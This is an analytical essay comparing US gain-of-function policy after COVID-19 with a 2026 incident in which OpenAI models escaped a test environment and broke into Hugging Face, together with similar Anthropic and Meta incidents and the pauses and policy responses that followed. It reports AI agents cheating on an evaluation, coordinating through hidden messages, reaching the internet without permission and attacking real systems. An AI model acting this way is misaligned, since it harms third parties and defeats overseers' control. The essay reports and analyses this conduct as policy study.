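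Even a narrow halt needs a definition of what it covers, and the definition was the weakest part of both the pause and P3CO. Some virologists complained that nobody can "reasonably anticipate" the properties of a virus before making it. Epstein answers that a rule meant to prevent a dangerous experiment has to rely on a forecast, because finishing the experiment first would defeat the purpose. A rule meant to prevent the training of a dangerous AI model would also have to rely on a forecast when nobody knows the model's abilities in advance. P3CO's record suggests that the forecast should not be left to the organisation that wants the work to go ahead.

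The government could restrict these experiments by withholding money because it funded many of them. It would have needed a new law, or new regulations under an existing one, to restrict privately funded laboratories. Private companies and their investors pay for the leading AI models, so a funding pause like the one in 2014 would affect almost none of that work.

The funding pause also did not bind other countries. Popular Science's *U.S. To Stop Funding Superviruses, For Now* noted at the time that some of the best-known experiments had taken place in the Netherlands. Fouchier had money from the European Union as well as from NIH, so the United States could withdraw only its own share. Laboratories abroad could continue, but there is little evidence that this pause drove projects out of the United States, as people often say pauses do. The 2012 moratorium reached further because its signatories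 worked in several countries, but it depended on a few dozen people who knew one another and could wait a year without losing much. Amodei and the other executives who called for a slowdown in 2026 would be asking their companies to give up much more.

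## Gain-of-function research after COVID-19

In 2025 and 2026 the US government barred federal funding for a wide range of experiments that might make a pathogen more dangerous, going well beyond its 2014 funding pause. It did so largely because many officials believed that COVID-19 had come from a laboratory in China, though nobody has established that it did.

### Where the pandemic came from

The first known cases of COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan, China, in December 2019. The two main explanations are that the virus passed to people from an animal, probably through the trade in live wild animals, or that it reached them through research, for instance when a scientist caught it in a laboratory or while collecting samples from bats.

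The first SARS virus reached people from animals sold in markets, so a natural origin for COVID-19 has a precedent. Many of the earliest known patients had worked at or lived near Wuhan's Huanan market, which sold live mammals. Swabs from its stalls contained the virus along with genetic material from raccoon dogs, which can catch it. But nobody has found an infected animal from the market, which the authorities closed and cleaned early on. Doctors who already suspected the market may also have looked harder for patients nearby.

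The case for a laboratory accident starts with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which held a large collection of bat coronaviruses and altered some of them in experiments. In 2018 the institute joined American scientists in a proposal to insert a furin cleavage site into SARS-like viruses. The virus that causes COVID-19 has such a site. The Pentagon's research agency rejected the proposal, and nobody has shown that the institute had the pandemic virus, or a close enough relative, before the outbreak. China has not shared the records that might settle the matter.

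American intelligence agencies are divided over the origin of COVID-19. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study* describes a January 2025 memo that listed the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Energy as favouring a laboratory origin, the CIA with low confidence. Four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured a natural origin. The CIA had only just taken a side, and news reports at the time attributed the change to a review of existing evidence rather than new intelligence. In June 2025 a WHO expert advisory group concluded that most of the available evidence pointed to animals, but that it could not rule out a laboratory accident without the Chinese records.

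A year later Tulsi Gabbard, the departing director of national intelligence, released nearly 400 pages under the headline *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*. Anthony Fauci had led the part of NIH that pays for most American research on infectious disease. *Tulsi Gabbard's Fauci Files Don't Prove What She Says They Prove* (DiResta, 2026) found that the documents confirmed only the already known fact that American money had supported coronavirus research involving the Wuhan institute. None of them identified an NIH-funded virus that became the pandemic virus. One document, a 2020 assessment by a national laboratory, gave the two explanations equal weight, according to The Statesman's *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified COVID-19 files alleging Fauci shaped virus-origin assessments*. The dispute over what remains secret continued into late November 2026, when a retired CIA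 officer challenged the government's reasons for withholding more records (Kamb, 2026, *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records*).

Even proof of a laboratory accident would not show that gain-of-function research caused the pandemic. A researcher could have caught an unaltered virus from a bat or a sample, and a ban on gain-of-function experiments would not have prevented that. In 2023, almost all the American intelligence agencies judged that SARS-CoV-2 had not been genetically engineered.

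The case for restricting gain-of-function experiments doesn't depend on where COVID-19 came from. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* points out that experts have argued about these experiments for decades and will continue to, whether or not anyone finds the virus's origin. Someone who is sure the virus came from the market in Wuhan can still object to making bird flu spread between mammals.

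### Five years from pandemic to restrictions

Between 2020 and 2023, American policy on these experiments hardly changed. P3CO, the review that examined four projects in seven years, stayed in place. In December 2022, Pannu, Palmer and colleagues were still asking for a "policy reset" in *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens*. Congress passed one restriction that month, barring HHS from funding work on potential pandemic pathogens by foreign institutions in "countries of concern", at least until a review was complete (PolicyRisk, *Title 42, §6627*).

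The White House published a broader policy in May 2024. According to University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), it extended special reviews to more experiments, though fewer than an earlier proposal would have covered. It put more weight on threats to crops and livestock, and required the closest scrutiny of attempts to recreate extinct pathogens. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Marc Lipsitch, the epidemiologist who had called for a halt in 2014, gave the policy an A minus but complained that the public would learn too little about the projects under review. Wolinetz (2024) told a Senate committee that American oversight of pathogen research was arguably the most rigorous in the world.

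The 2024 policy was due to take effect in May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and required the White House's science office to replace the policy within 120 days. Lipsitch said he would have been 95 percent supportive if another administration had issued the order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. By July NIH had suspended dozens of grants. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) protested on behalf of 40 organisations that some of these grants funded research long recognised as essential to public health.

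The science office approved the new policy on 20 July 2026, more than ten months after its deadline, and HHS announced it eight days later. The policy applies to every federal agency that funds life sciences research, though people often call it the HHS policy.

### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which an experiment must meet two conditions to count as. First, it must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes:

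- making the harm that a biological agent causes worse, which includes creating "mirror" organisms, built from mirror images of the molecules in normal life;
- weakening immunity or the effect of a vaccine;
- making the agent resistant to drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
- changing which species or tissues it can infect;
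- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

Second, the work must be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences". One example in the policy is a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system.

The ferret experiments of 2011 would fail this test easily, since their purpose was to make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals. Less obvious cases fall into a separate category with its own treatment:

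| Category | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | Prohibited |
| Research that could potentially have one of the seven outcomes, with serious consequences | Allowed only after outside review |
| Research in a country of concern, or abroad by an institution or person of concern | Prohibited |
| Other risky research in countries with inadequate oversight | Allowed only after the funding agency assesses the risk |

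Scientists must state in writing whether their proposal falls into either of the first two categories, and their institution must certify the application. The funding agency then checks the answers. Proposals in the second category go to a single review body for the whole government. Its members are officials and experts with no conflict of interest, in fields from microbiology to law enforcement. The body normally has 90 days to make a recommendation. It also receives the statements of scientists who say their work needs no review, and may audit up to a quarter of those statements each year. Under P3CO, an agency that did not refer a project faced no such check.

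The policy calls this body an "independent third-party" reviewer, but the agencies that fund the research set it up and still make the final decision on each grant. It does have to publish an annual report on its recommendations, which P3CO never did.

If an experiment unexpectedly proves dangerous, the scientist must stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. The rules now also cover what scientists find after making a virus, which partly addresses some virologists' complaint that nobody can predict its properties beforehand. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years.

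The policy applies to foreign laboratories only if they receive American funding. HHS has asked other governments to join in, but they can still fund the experiments themselves. The ban also excludes privately funded work in the United States, which could be stopped only by a new law, according to a footnote in the policy. Institutions that receive federal money must report any such work paid for from other sources, while those that receive none are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar reviews.

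Purely computational work is exempt unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. A scientist may use federal money to design a new pathogen on a computer, and the restrictions begin when somebody plans to make it. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that the White House will convene a group to monitor research that combines AI and biology. The newsletter *Five Things* objected that taxpayers could still pay for the information somebody else needs to do the experiment. This objection has force because a design can be copied and sent abroad in seconds, but a ban on such work would also cover a lot of vaccine design.

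The government planned to put most of this into practice by mid-November 2026, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The last deadlines fall in January 2027. The 2025 suspension stays in force until the agencies have issued their guidance and the review system exists. After that, work in the second category can resume if it passes review, but the prohibited experiments have no restart condition.

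### Too broad, or overdue?

ASM (2026) argued that the definitions would impede work on infectious disease and relabel some research that had followed every rule as "dangerous". Reardon (2026) reported in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thought the policy was meant to discourage all kinds of infectious disease research. Lipsitch told Reardon that agencies could make the policy anything from too permissive to too restrictive.

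The policy's text supports Lipsitch. *Five Things* warned that the ban might cover routine work, such as making a harmless microbe resistant to an antibiotic. Resistance is one of the seven outcomes, but it is hard to see how this experiment could overwhelm a health system, so on a plain reading the ban does not cover it. The same change in a tuberculosis bacterium is much harder to classify. The policy defines "potential" as a likelihood that experts would consider non-trivial, but it doesn't define "substantial risk", the phrase that separates banned experiments from reviewable ones. P3CO had the same problem with "reasonably anticipated". A scientist who could lose five years of funding for misjudging whether an experiment is banned may choose another project.

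Some researchers also resent the prospect of new rules. *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (Undark, 2024) reported that they thought the rules would hold back American science in response to other people's alleged lapses thousands of miles away.

Supporters reply that the old reviews were too weak to stop anything. Reason (2025) pointed out that the HHS panel never vetted the coronavirus experiments that NIH had funded in Wuhan. NIH disputed that these were the kind of gain-of-function research the panel was meant to review, which shows how much depended on the definition. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said the new policy replaced "weak oversight" with enforceable rules, according to HHS's *Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. The virologist Wain-Hobson, in *Caring, the problem within*, welcomed the executive order after what he counted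 as 13 years of inaction, though he admitted it came from "a most unexpected quarter".

P3CO's record shows that the old reviews were weak, as the supporters say. But weak review is a much stronger argument for the new review body and its audits than for banning experiments under a definition that even Lipsitch finds vague.

### Soares's argument, four years on

Soares wrote *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* in 2022, when there was still little sign of any of this. In early 2021 he had urged people who worried about AI to treat pandemic policy as a practice run. By the following year he thought that governments had failed it. His argument goes roughly like this:

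- P1: COVID-19 was an enormous warning about pandemics. It cost trillions of dollars and tens of millions of lives.
- P2: Stopping gain-of-function research should be much easier than restraining AI, because governments pay for much of it, few people want it, and the danger is easier to explain.
- P3: Governments did approximately nothing about it.
- Conclusion: A warning shot from AI will not make governments respond sensibly either.

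One reader asked at the time whether Soares would change his estimate if governments restricted gain-of-function research within the next year. The American government restricted it two and a half years later, so P3 is no longer true of the country that matters most to the argument. The claim that this research's survival proves governments ignore warnings is therefore out of date.

This weakens the argument but does little to support the prediction of a halt. Soares reasoned from gain-of-function research, which he considered the easy case, to the harder case of AI. A government's failure at an easy task is a good reason to doubt it will manage a harder one, but success at the easy task is little evidence that it will. An American president could stop funding for gain-of-function research with a signature, and no large industry stood to lose. The leading AI companies, by contrast, have private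 funding and many customers.

People who share Soares's view can also say that the restrictions are a poor example of a government learning from a disaster, partly because they came so late. The executive order came more than five years after the pandemic began, and the policy more than a year after that. If a government took that long to respond to an AI disaster, the technology would have changed greatly by then. ChatGPT did not exist five years before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face.

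The order's motive was also partisan. It came from an administration whose leading figures already blamed the Wuhan institute and Fauci, not from a discovery about the virus, and *Five Things* traces the order's political origin entirely to that theory. If the order depended on who won the 2024 election, a forecast about AI has to include a guess about who will be in office and whom they will want to blame.

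Soares complained that governments were still paying for dangerous research and neglecting work that might help, such as better vaccine infrastructure. The new policy addresses the first complaint but not the second. The policy exempts private laboratories, and no other country has followed. Wain-Hobson names Canada, Japan, Australia and European countries among those that have not. Soares also wrote that the world was nowhere near a global ban on such research, which is still true. Patnaik (2026), in *Beyond Fauci*, describes oversight worldwide as still national and fragmented.

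These replies defend the argument if it predicted that governments would not respond *well*, but not if it predicted that nothing would change. A late, partisan and badly aimed ban is still a change, and scientists lost grants because of it. The replies also risk counting both inaction and action as evidence that governments are hopeless.

Other readers of the 2022 post objected more simply that COVID-19 was a single example. One wrote that governments had acted firmly on other threats, including the Y2K computer bug and asteroids. A defender of Soares answered that AI is a harder problem than any of these, so governments would have to do better than they ever have. That may be right, but it is a claim about how hard AI is, and the history of virus research offers little evidence for it.

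The restrictions fit surprisingly well with one part of lc's opposite forecast, that governments act when there is somebody to blame. American policy changed most after people who blamed a laboratory took power, even though the evidence had barely changed. On this view, an accident's political effect depends on how many powerful people hold somebody responsible for it, whether or not they are correct. After an AI accident, governments might restrict a company that is slow to explain what happened, even for something its models did not do.

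### Virology as a warning and as a model

Two writers compared AI with virus research in the autumn and late summer of 2026, and drew on opposite pictures of virology.

Joe Borelli's August column in the Washington Examiner presents gain-of-function research as a field that experts ran recklessly until it caused a pandemic. Borelli thinks AI has now had its own "lab leaks". He wants general guardrails, a law requiring companies to report AI incidents, and a federal order on cyber threats extended to models that companies use only internally. He also wants the government to be able to limit the speed of AI development, but thinks this would be futile unless China accepted the same limits.

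Borelli treats the laboratory origin of COVID-19 as an established fact, which it is not, but his proposals don't depend on it. The Sverdlovsk anthrax leak, which Soviet officials blamed on bad meat for 13 years, is undisputed and is a better argument for compulsory reporting. His condition about China is hard to reconcile with his approval of the gain-of-function ban, which the United States adopted alone. He might answer that a country loses less by falling behind in risky virus experiments than in AI.

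Angela Rasmussen, who co-wrote one of the main studies tracing the pandemic to the Huanan market, writes from the other side of the origins debate. In her October satire, "Lab 1" lets a new virus escape into a competitor's laboratory, then another into Europe, and admits it only when the competitor is about to report it. "Lab 2" has its own leaks and boasts about how dangerous its viruses are. Lab 1's viruses go on to infect the government of Australia. After each episode, an imaginary member of the public reacts, at first mildly suggesting that somebody should investigate and eventually concluding that these people should not be regulating themselves.

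The joke works because readers would never accept such conduct from virologists. It is less fair as a comparison of harm, because an escaped virus can spread through a population for years, whereas the AI escapes of 2026 were break-ins that people could stop by shutting the models down. Rasmussen partly concedes this by making the first viruses too mild for anyone to notice.

Borelli and Rasmussen both want outside oversight of AI companies. They disagree mainly about virology, where the everyday safety rules support Rasmussen and P3CO's record supports Borelli. A law requiring AI companies to report incidents could have the same weakness as P3CO if it let each company decide what counted as an incident.

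## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026

The AI industry had its own well-documented escape in July 2026, when several OpenAI models got out of their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack, and had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from attacking real systems. Nobody had told the models to break into Hugging Face, but they were trying to cheat on the test and had inferred that the answers might be there.

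### The break-in and the harm it did

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage, though the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Many agents, which were copies of a model each working on its own task, left messages for one another and divided up the work. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and refused to join. The test contained 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and nearly all the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. Many agents had already found answers that OpenAI's scoring program would have accepted, so they gained nothing by breaking in.

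The main attack began on the weekend of 11–12 July. Hugging Face stopped it, disclosed it on 16 July and reported it to the police without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's security staff noticed suspicious activity on their own network on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) admitted that its models had carried out the attack.

The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one, and copied four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into four accounts on other companies' services and into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI said the attack did not affect its customers' data.

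The incident fits the definition of a warning shot, since it revealed a danger and did limited harm, and OpenAI now uses the term itself. The harm stayed small mainly because Hugging Face's staff stopped the attack and the models were only looking for test answers. OpenAI's safeguards did little to limit it, because the strongest ones were off. The models could have done more harm, since they had gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud. Booth (2026) pointed out in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

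### Warnings before July

OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier. In late May one team noticed an agent using the hidden message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call traced it to the agents but let the evaluation continue. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded a shared service, the security team closed some of the gaps. Evaluations resumed, and by 8 July the agents were getting out again. OpenAI later acknowledged that the leaders who handled the July problem had not understood what the agents' messages meant.

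OODA Loop's *OpenAI hacking incident exposes mounting risks in AI arms race* reports that the Financial Times interviewed more than half a dozen people with knowledge of the matter, some of whom said OpenAI had been warned that its training methods could lead to a breakaway hacking incident. In a passage quoted by The Stack, the newspaper reported that earlier tests had shown models could escape and attempt real-world damage. An anonymous OpenAI employee also told Booth that related incidents "have been happening for a while" inside the company.

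These sources are anonymous, and it isn't clear who gave the warnings or how specific they were. But OpenAI's own investigation supports the substance of the warnings. It found that training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around the limits of their tasks, which may have made the research model more likely to do so in July.

Similarly, after the Davis-Besse near miss of 1977, people noticed the fault and described it correctly, but their warning did not reach those who could have acted on it. OpenAI had less excuse than the nuclear industry, because the people who saw the problem in May worked for the same company as those who restarted the evaluations in July.

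### Escapes at Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs. It found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. In the most serious, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the organisations by then, and neither had noticed anything.

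Claude reached the internet without forcing its way out, because Anthropic and an outside testing company had mistakenly left access open while telling the models that they had none. Meta reported the same kind of mistake in its own tests, according to Londoño. In September Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and raised its count to four incidents, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

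The closest historical parallel is the Cutter polio vaccine accident of 1955, which led inspectors to check Cutter's competitors, whose methods turned out to have weaknesses too. In 2026 the AI companies checked themselves, and only if they chose to. In the week of OpenAI's disclosure, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* warned that the silence of Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI did not prove they had had no such incidents. Meta disclosed one less than three weeks later.

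### What the companies stopped

OpenAI and Anthropic halted several kinds of work over the summer. Much of it was reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks.

| Company | What stopped | How long | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research runs in which models could execute code or reach the internet | Varied; some still paused on 18 August | Tighter security for each run |
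| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its newest models meant for release | Two weeks | Stronger test environments and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
| Anthropic | All cybersecurity evaluations | From 23 July; running again by 31 August | Real-time monitoring and stronger isolation |
| Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement learning tasks | Several weeks; some still paused on 31 August | Monitoring and, for some tasks, a manual review |

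Both companies chose to stop, kept selling their existing models, and decided for themselves when they had done enough to restart. The flu researchers who paused their experiments in 2012 also decided for themselves when they had met their condition for restarting, but that condition was vague, whereas the AI companies described theirs in some detail. OpenAI, for example, now expects staff to stop an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alarm is false. Two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated how OpenAI's models had behaved, but OpenAI set the terms for restarting.

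The losses from stopping seem to have been modest. Forlini reported that experts estimated the computing cost of OpenAI's investigation at $4 million to $15 million. The new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the cost of running the monitored models. OpenAI also cited "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no figure. Nobody knows what further incidents the pauses prevented, and the argument from regret is hard to settle for reactors for the same reason.

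Anthropic also asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow new rules, set out on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Hacking tests should by default have no internet access, testers should confirm this before each evaluation, and a monitor should end any run in which the model goes outside the limits of the exercise. Anthropic said it was following the same rules in its own tests.

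### The "Critical" rating and the release of Astra

OpenAI announced its two-week pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), citing mainly the Hugging Face incident and Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the incident but might itself be dangerous. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Yet in a briefing that day its head of research, Mia Glaese, said that everything it was doing aimed to prevent another such incident, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident*. OpenAI later also described the pause as a response to the incident. So the incident probably led to the pause, although the concern about Astra gave OpenAI another reason to keep some work on hold.

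Astra mattered because OpenAI had promised to halt development of any model that reached the "Critical" risk level until it had specified adequate safeguards. "Critical" is the top level in the company's Preparedness Framework, a voluntary safety policy. A model reaches it for hacking if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

Several outside experts thought the models behind the July attack had already reached that level (Nolan, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already passed its own red lines*, 2026). One of them, Tyler Johnson of the watchdog group the Midas Project, admitted that the definition left room for dispute because it requires a model to exploit flaws "of all severity levels". OpenAI did not answer the question directly. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier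 of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. On 1 September it confirmed the rating, its first, although Astra had not broken into another company. OpenAI never gave the rating to the research model that had. As the American reviews of virus research showed, a rule that depends on a forecast of danger needs a clear definition. It also needs someone other than the interested party to apply it.

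Astra went on sale on 3 September, less than four weeks after the warning. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced hacking abilities at first, and OpenAI planned to extend access later to people who defend computer systems. Automatic monitors stop the model if it seems to be acting without permission. In a test of attempts to trick it, Astra refused 91.5 percent of harmful requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

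The most relevant test, which OpenAI based on the July incident, gave models very hard hacking tasks and let them try to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so in 56 percent of runs and Astra in none. This is good evidence that OpenAI corrected the behaviour it had seen, but OpenAI designed the test itself around an accident it already understood. Similarly, the changes to the RBMK reactors after Chernobyl made a repeat of that accident less likely without showing what other kinds of failure were possible.

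### What governments did

No government ordered OpenAI's pause. A White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay to Astra (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The administration's reviews of new models were also voluntary. In early August, five senators complained that these reviews were unpredictable and their standards opaque (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

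The day after OpenAI's disclosure, two U.S. representatives, one from each party, unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require large AI companies to report safety incidents and build a way to shut their systems down, with fines of up to $20 million a day (Klonick, 2026, *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed*). In August, nineteen House members asked the Speaker to hold hearings with the companies' chief executives, writing that Congress had "so far completely failed to respond" to the threats from AI (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026). Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a stricter bill in September. Neither bill had become law by early December.

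State officials relied on existing laws. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and other states' attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents. But state laws written for AI hardly applied. California's law requires the largest developers to report an incident only if it kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running, as KQED explained. New York's RAISE Act has a similarly high threshold. Its sponsor, Alex Bores, said the version the legislature first passed would have required OpenAI to report the incident, but that OpenAI and others had lobbied to weaken it.

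On 4 September the lawmakers who wrote three state AI laws asked the companies to negotiate a voluntary "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that outsiders could verify (New York State Assembly (2026)). They said AI was moving too fast to wait for legislation, though they also wanted government action.

By December, the companies had changed their practices far more than governments had changed the law, whereas after Three Mile Island the nuclear regulator paused licensing on its own authority. The 2026 incident is evidence against the prediction that an accident would bring a halt, at least when the accident is this small and the country has no such regulator. It is also evidence against the broadest form of the prediction that nothing would change, since two leading companies stopped some of their work.

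### The case for stopping or slowing down

People who argued about the incident seldom mentioned reactor accidents or laboratory escapes. When they brought up nuclear history, they usually meant the bomb.

Sanders wrote on 10 August to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. (Londoño's reply names Google instead of Meta.) The central argument of the letter, Sanders (2026), needs no analogy:

- P1: All three companies promised to pause if their AI became too dangerous for their safeguards.
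- P2: AI has now reached that point.
- Conclusion: The companies should keep their word and pause AI development.

The letter's only nuclear reference is a remark by the head of the CIA that AI models are "akin to digital nuclear weapons". P2 had some support, since OpenAI had announced three days earlier that Astra might be Critical. P1 is true, but the promises were narrower than the pause Sanders wanted. OpenAI had promised to stop until it had adequate safeguards, and it could argue that it had done so by delaying Astra. A company that writes its own promise can also decide what it means or drop it, which is a reason to want a law. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause.

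The bill that Sanders and Casar announced on 3 September would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules and set up a review process. The sponsors make an argument close to the one from equal treatment. Casar called AI "less regulated than the average food truck", and the announcement from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, compares the proposed prison terms with those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Neither comparison involves an accident, but the condition for ending the pause resembles Japan's condition for restarting reactors after Fukushima. The first reactor to restart under Japan's new rules did so nearly three years after the new regulator began work, so a pause of this kind could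 be long.

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI came closer to applying the argument from equal treatment to accidents. He compared OpenAI with Taylor Farms, a food company that had withdrawn its lettuce indefinitely while regulators investigated an outbreak of illness possibly linked to it. OpenAI could answer that customers never received the version of its models that attacked Hugging Face, because it had turned off their normal safeguards for the test. That is a better reason to keep selling the models than to keep testing them in the same way.

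Other critics wanted rules rather than a stop. On 30 July, 15 signatories told President Trump in a letter organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), "We could not have asked for a clearer warning shot." The signatories, 12 of whom represented organisations, asked for a federal investigation with independent auditors, followed by clear rules for testing and reporting. They did not cite the similar investigation that followed Three Mile Island. One signatory, Nate Soares, had argued in 2022 that warning shots would not change much, but he now sounded less certain. "Will this wake them up? Hopefully. I'm not sure," he said in *AI models' loss of human control sparks 'told-you-so' moment*.

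In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" AI development, but did not ask for an immediate pause (text in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). Their main reason was that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. That argument does not depend on any accident, and it fits none of the five accident analogies. According to Axios, two signatories from OpenAI did use nuclear comparisons, but one was to a runaway chain reaction and the other to the Manhattan Project.

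In a June essay, before the incident, Dario Amodei argued for regulation by comparing AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs. He proposed that advanced models go through technical testing, as aeroplanes do. This is a moderate version of the argument from equal treatment, and it does not use nuclear or laboratory analogies. Aviation authorities sometimes ground every aircraft of one type after a crash, so the comparison with aeroplanes could also support a halt. In September, Amodei called for AI development to slow down. He wanted companies to coordinate, and asked the government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that they could hold safety talks. Anthropic had argued on 31 August that any arrangement should be lawful and verifiable.

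The legal worry was real, since chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in September, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development as a way to limit competition. AI companies differ in this respect from the flu researchers of 2012, who could agree to stop their experiments without anyone suspecting them of limiting competition.

### The case for continuing

Londoño, who argues for continuing AI development, blames the Anthropic and Meta incidents on people who set up the tests badly, and thinks it would be unfair to hold back AI because of their mistakes. He accepts that OpenAI's incident was a more serious loss of control, but thinks its lessons will help companies build better test environments. He adds that a pause would let attackers catch up with the people who defend computer systems.

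Anthropic's findings have since weakened the first part of this. On 31 August the company blamed its incidents partly on its models, which had explained away evidence that they were attacking real systems and were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. In all four runs of the most serious incident, the model eventually recognised that the target was real but did not stop for that reason. A misplaced internet connection made the attacks possible, but a better-behaved model would have made less use of it.

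A stronger argument for continuing is that newer models may behave better. The latest of the three Claude models stopped when it identified its target as real, and Astra did not attempt the cheating that GPT-5.6 Sol had. But Anthropic warned against reading much into three uncontrolled cases. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was more capable than Sol, so greater capability does not by itself bring better behaviour.

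How much a pause in training would hurt defenders depends on its length. They would keep the models they already have. Hugging Face had begun to contain and reconstruct the attack with open-source models before OpenAI contacted it, so it didn't need the newest model to respond. But attackers and foreign developers would keep improving during a long pause, and a defender's advantage could disappear.

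Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put the international version of this argument more bluntly. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said in early September, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead in AI. His argument would apply whatever the size of the accident, so it isn't one of the five accident analogies. It resembles President Carter's case for keeping nuclear power after Three Mile Island, because both men gave a reason to accept a risk without estimating how large it was.

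The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" shared Bessent's premise that stopping alone puts a country at a disadvantage, and concluded that countries should find a way to slow down together. Bessent's argument counts against a pause by the United States alone, but it applies to a joint pause only if China would refuse or cheat, which he asserted but did not show.

### Huang's condition and Klonick's warning

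Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, thought the companies should stop presenting themselves as helpless. If they could not contain their experiments, he said in September, "we have to shut the labs down" (TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut* (2026)). He believed they could contain them, and that existing laws were enough to punish those who did damage. Huang has an interest in AI's growth, since Nvidia sells the chips companies use to train AI and now owns Hugging Face.

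Huang's statement resembles the argument from equal treatment, but its condition for closure is stricter. A company would have to be unable to prevent a harmful escape, not merely have had one. He cited no reactor or laboratory. Some people close to the problem think his condition might be met. The OpenAI employee who spoke to Booth said it was "impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do", and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, doubted that even the best containment would always be good enough. If they are right about models that could do serious damage, Huang's standard would require closing the laboratories. Huang also relies on existing laws, but laws that punish damage apply only after it is done, and the laws written for AI did not require OpenAI to report this incident.

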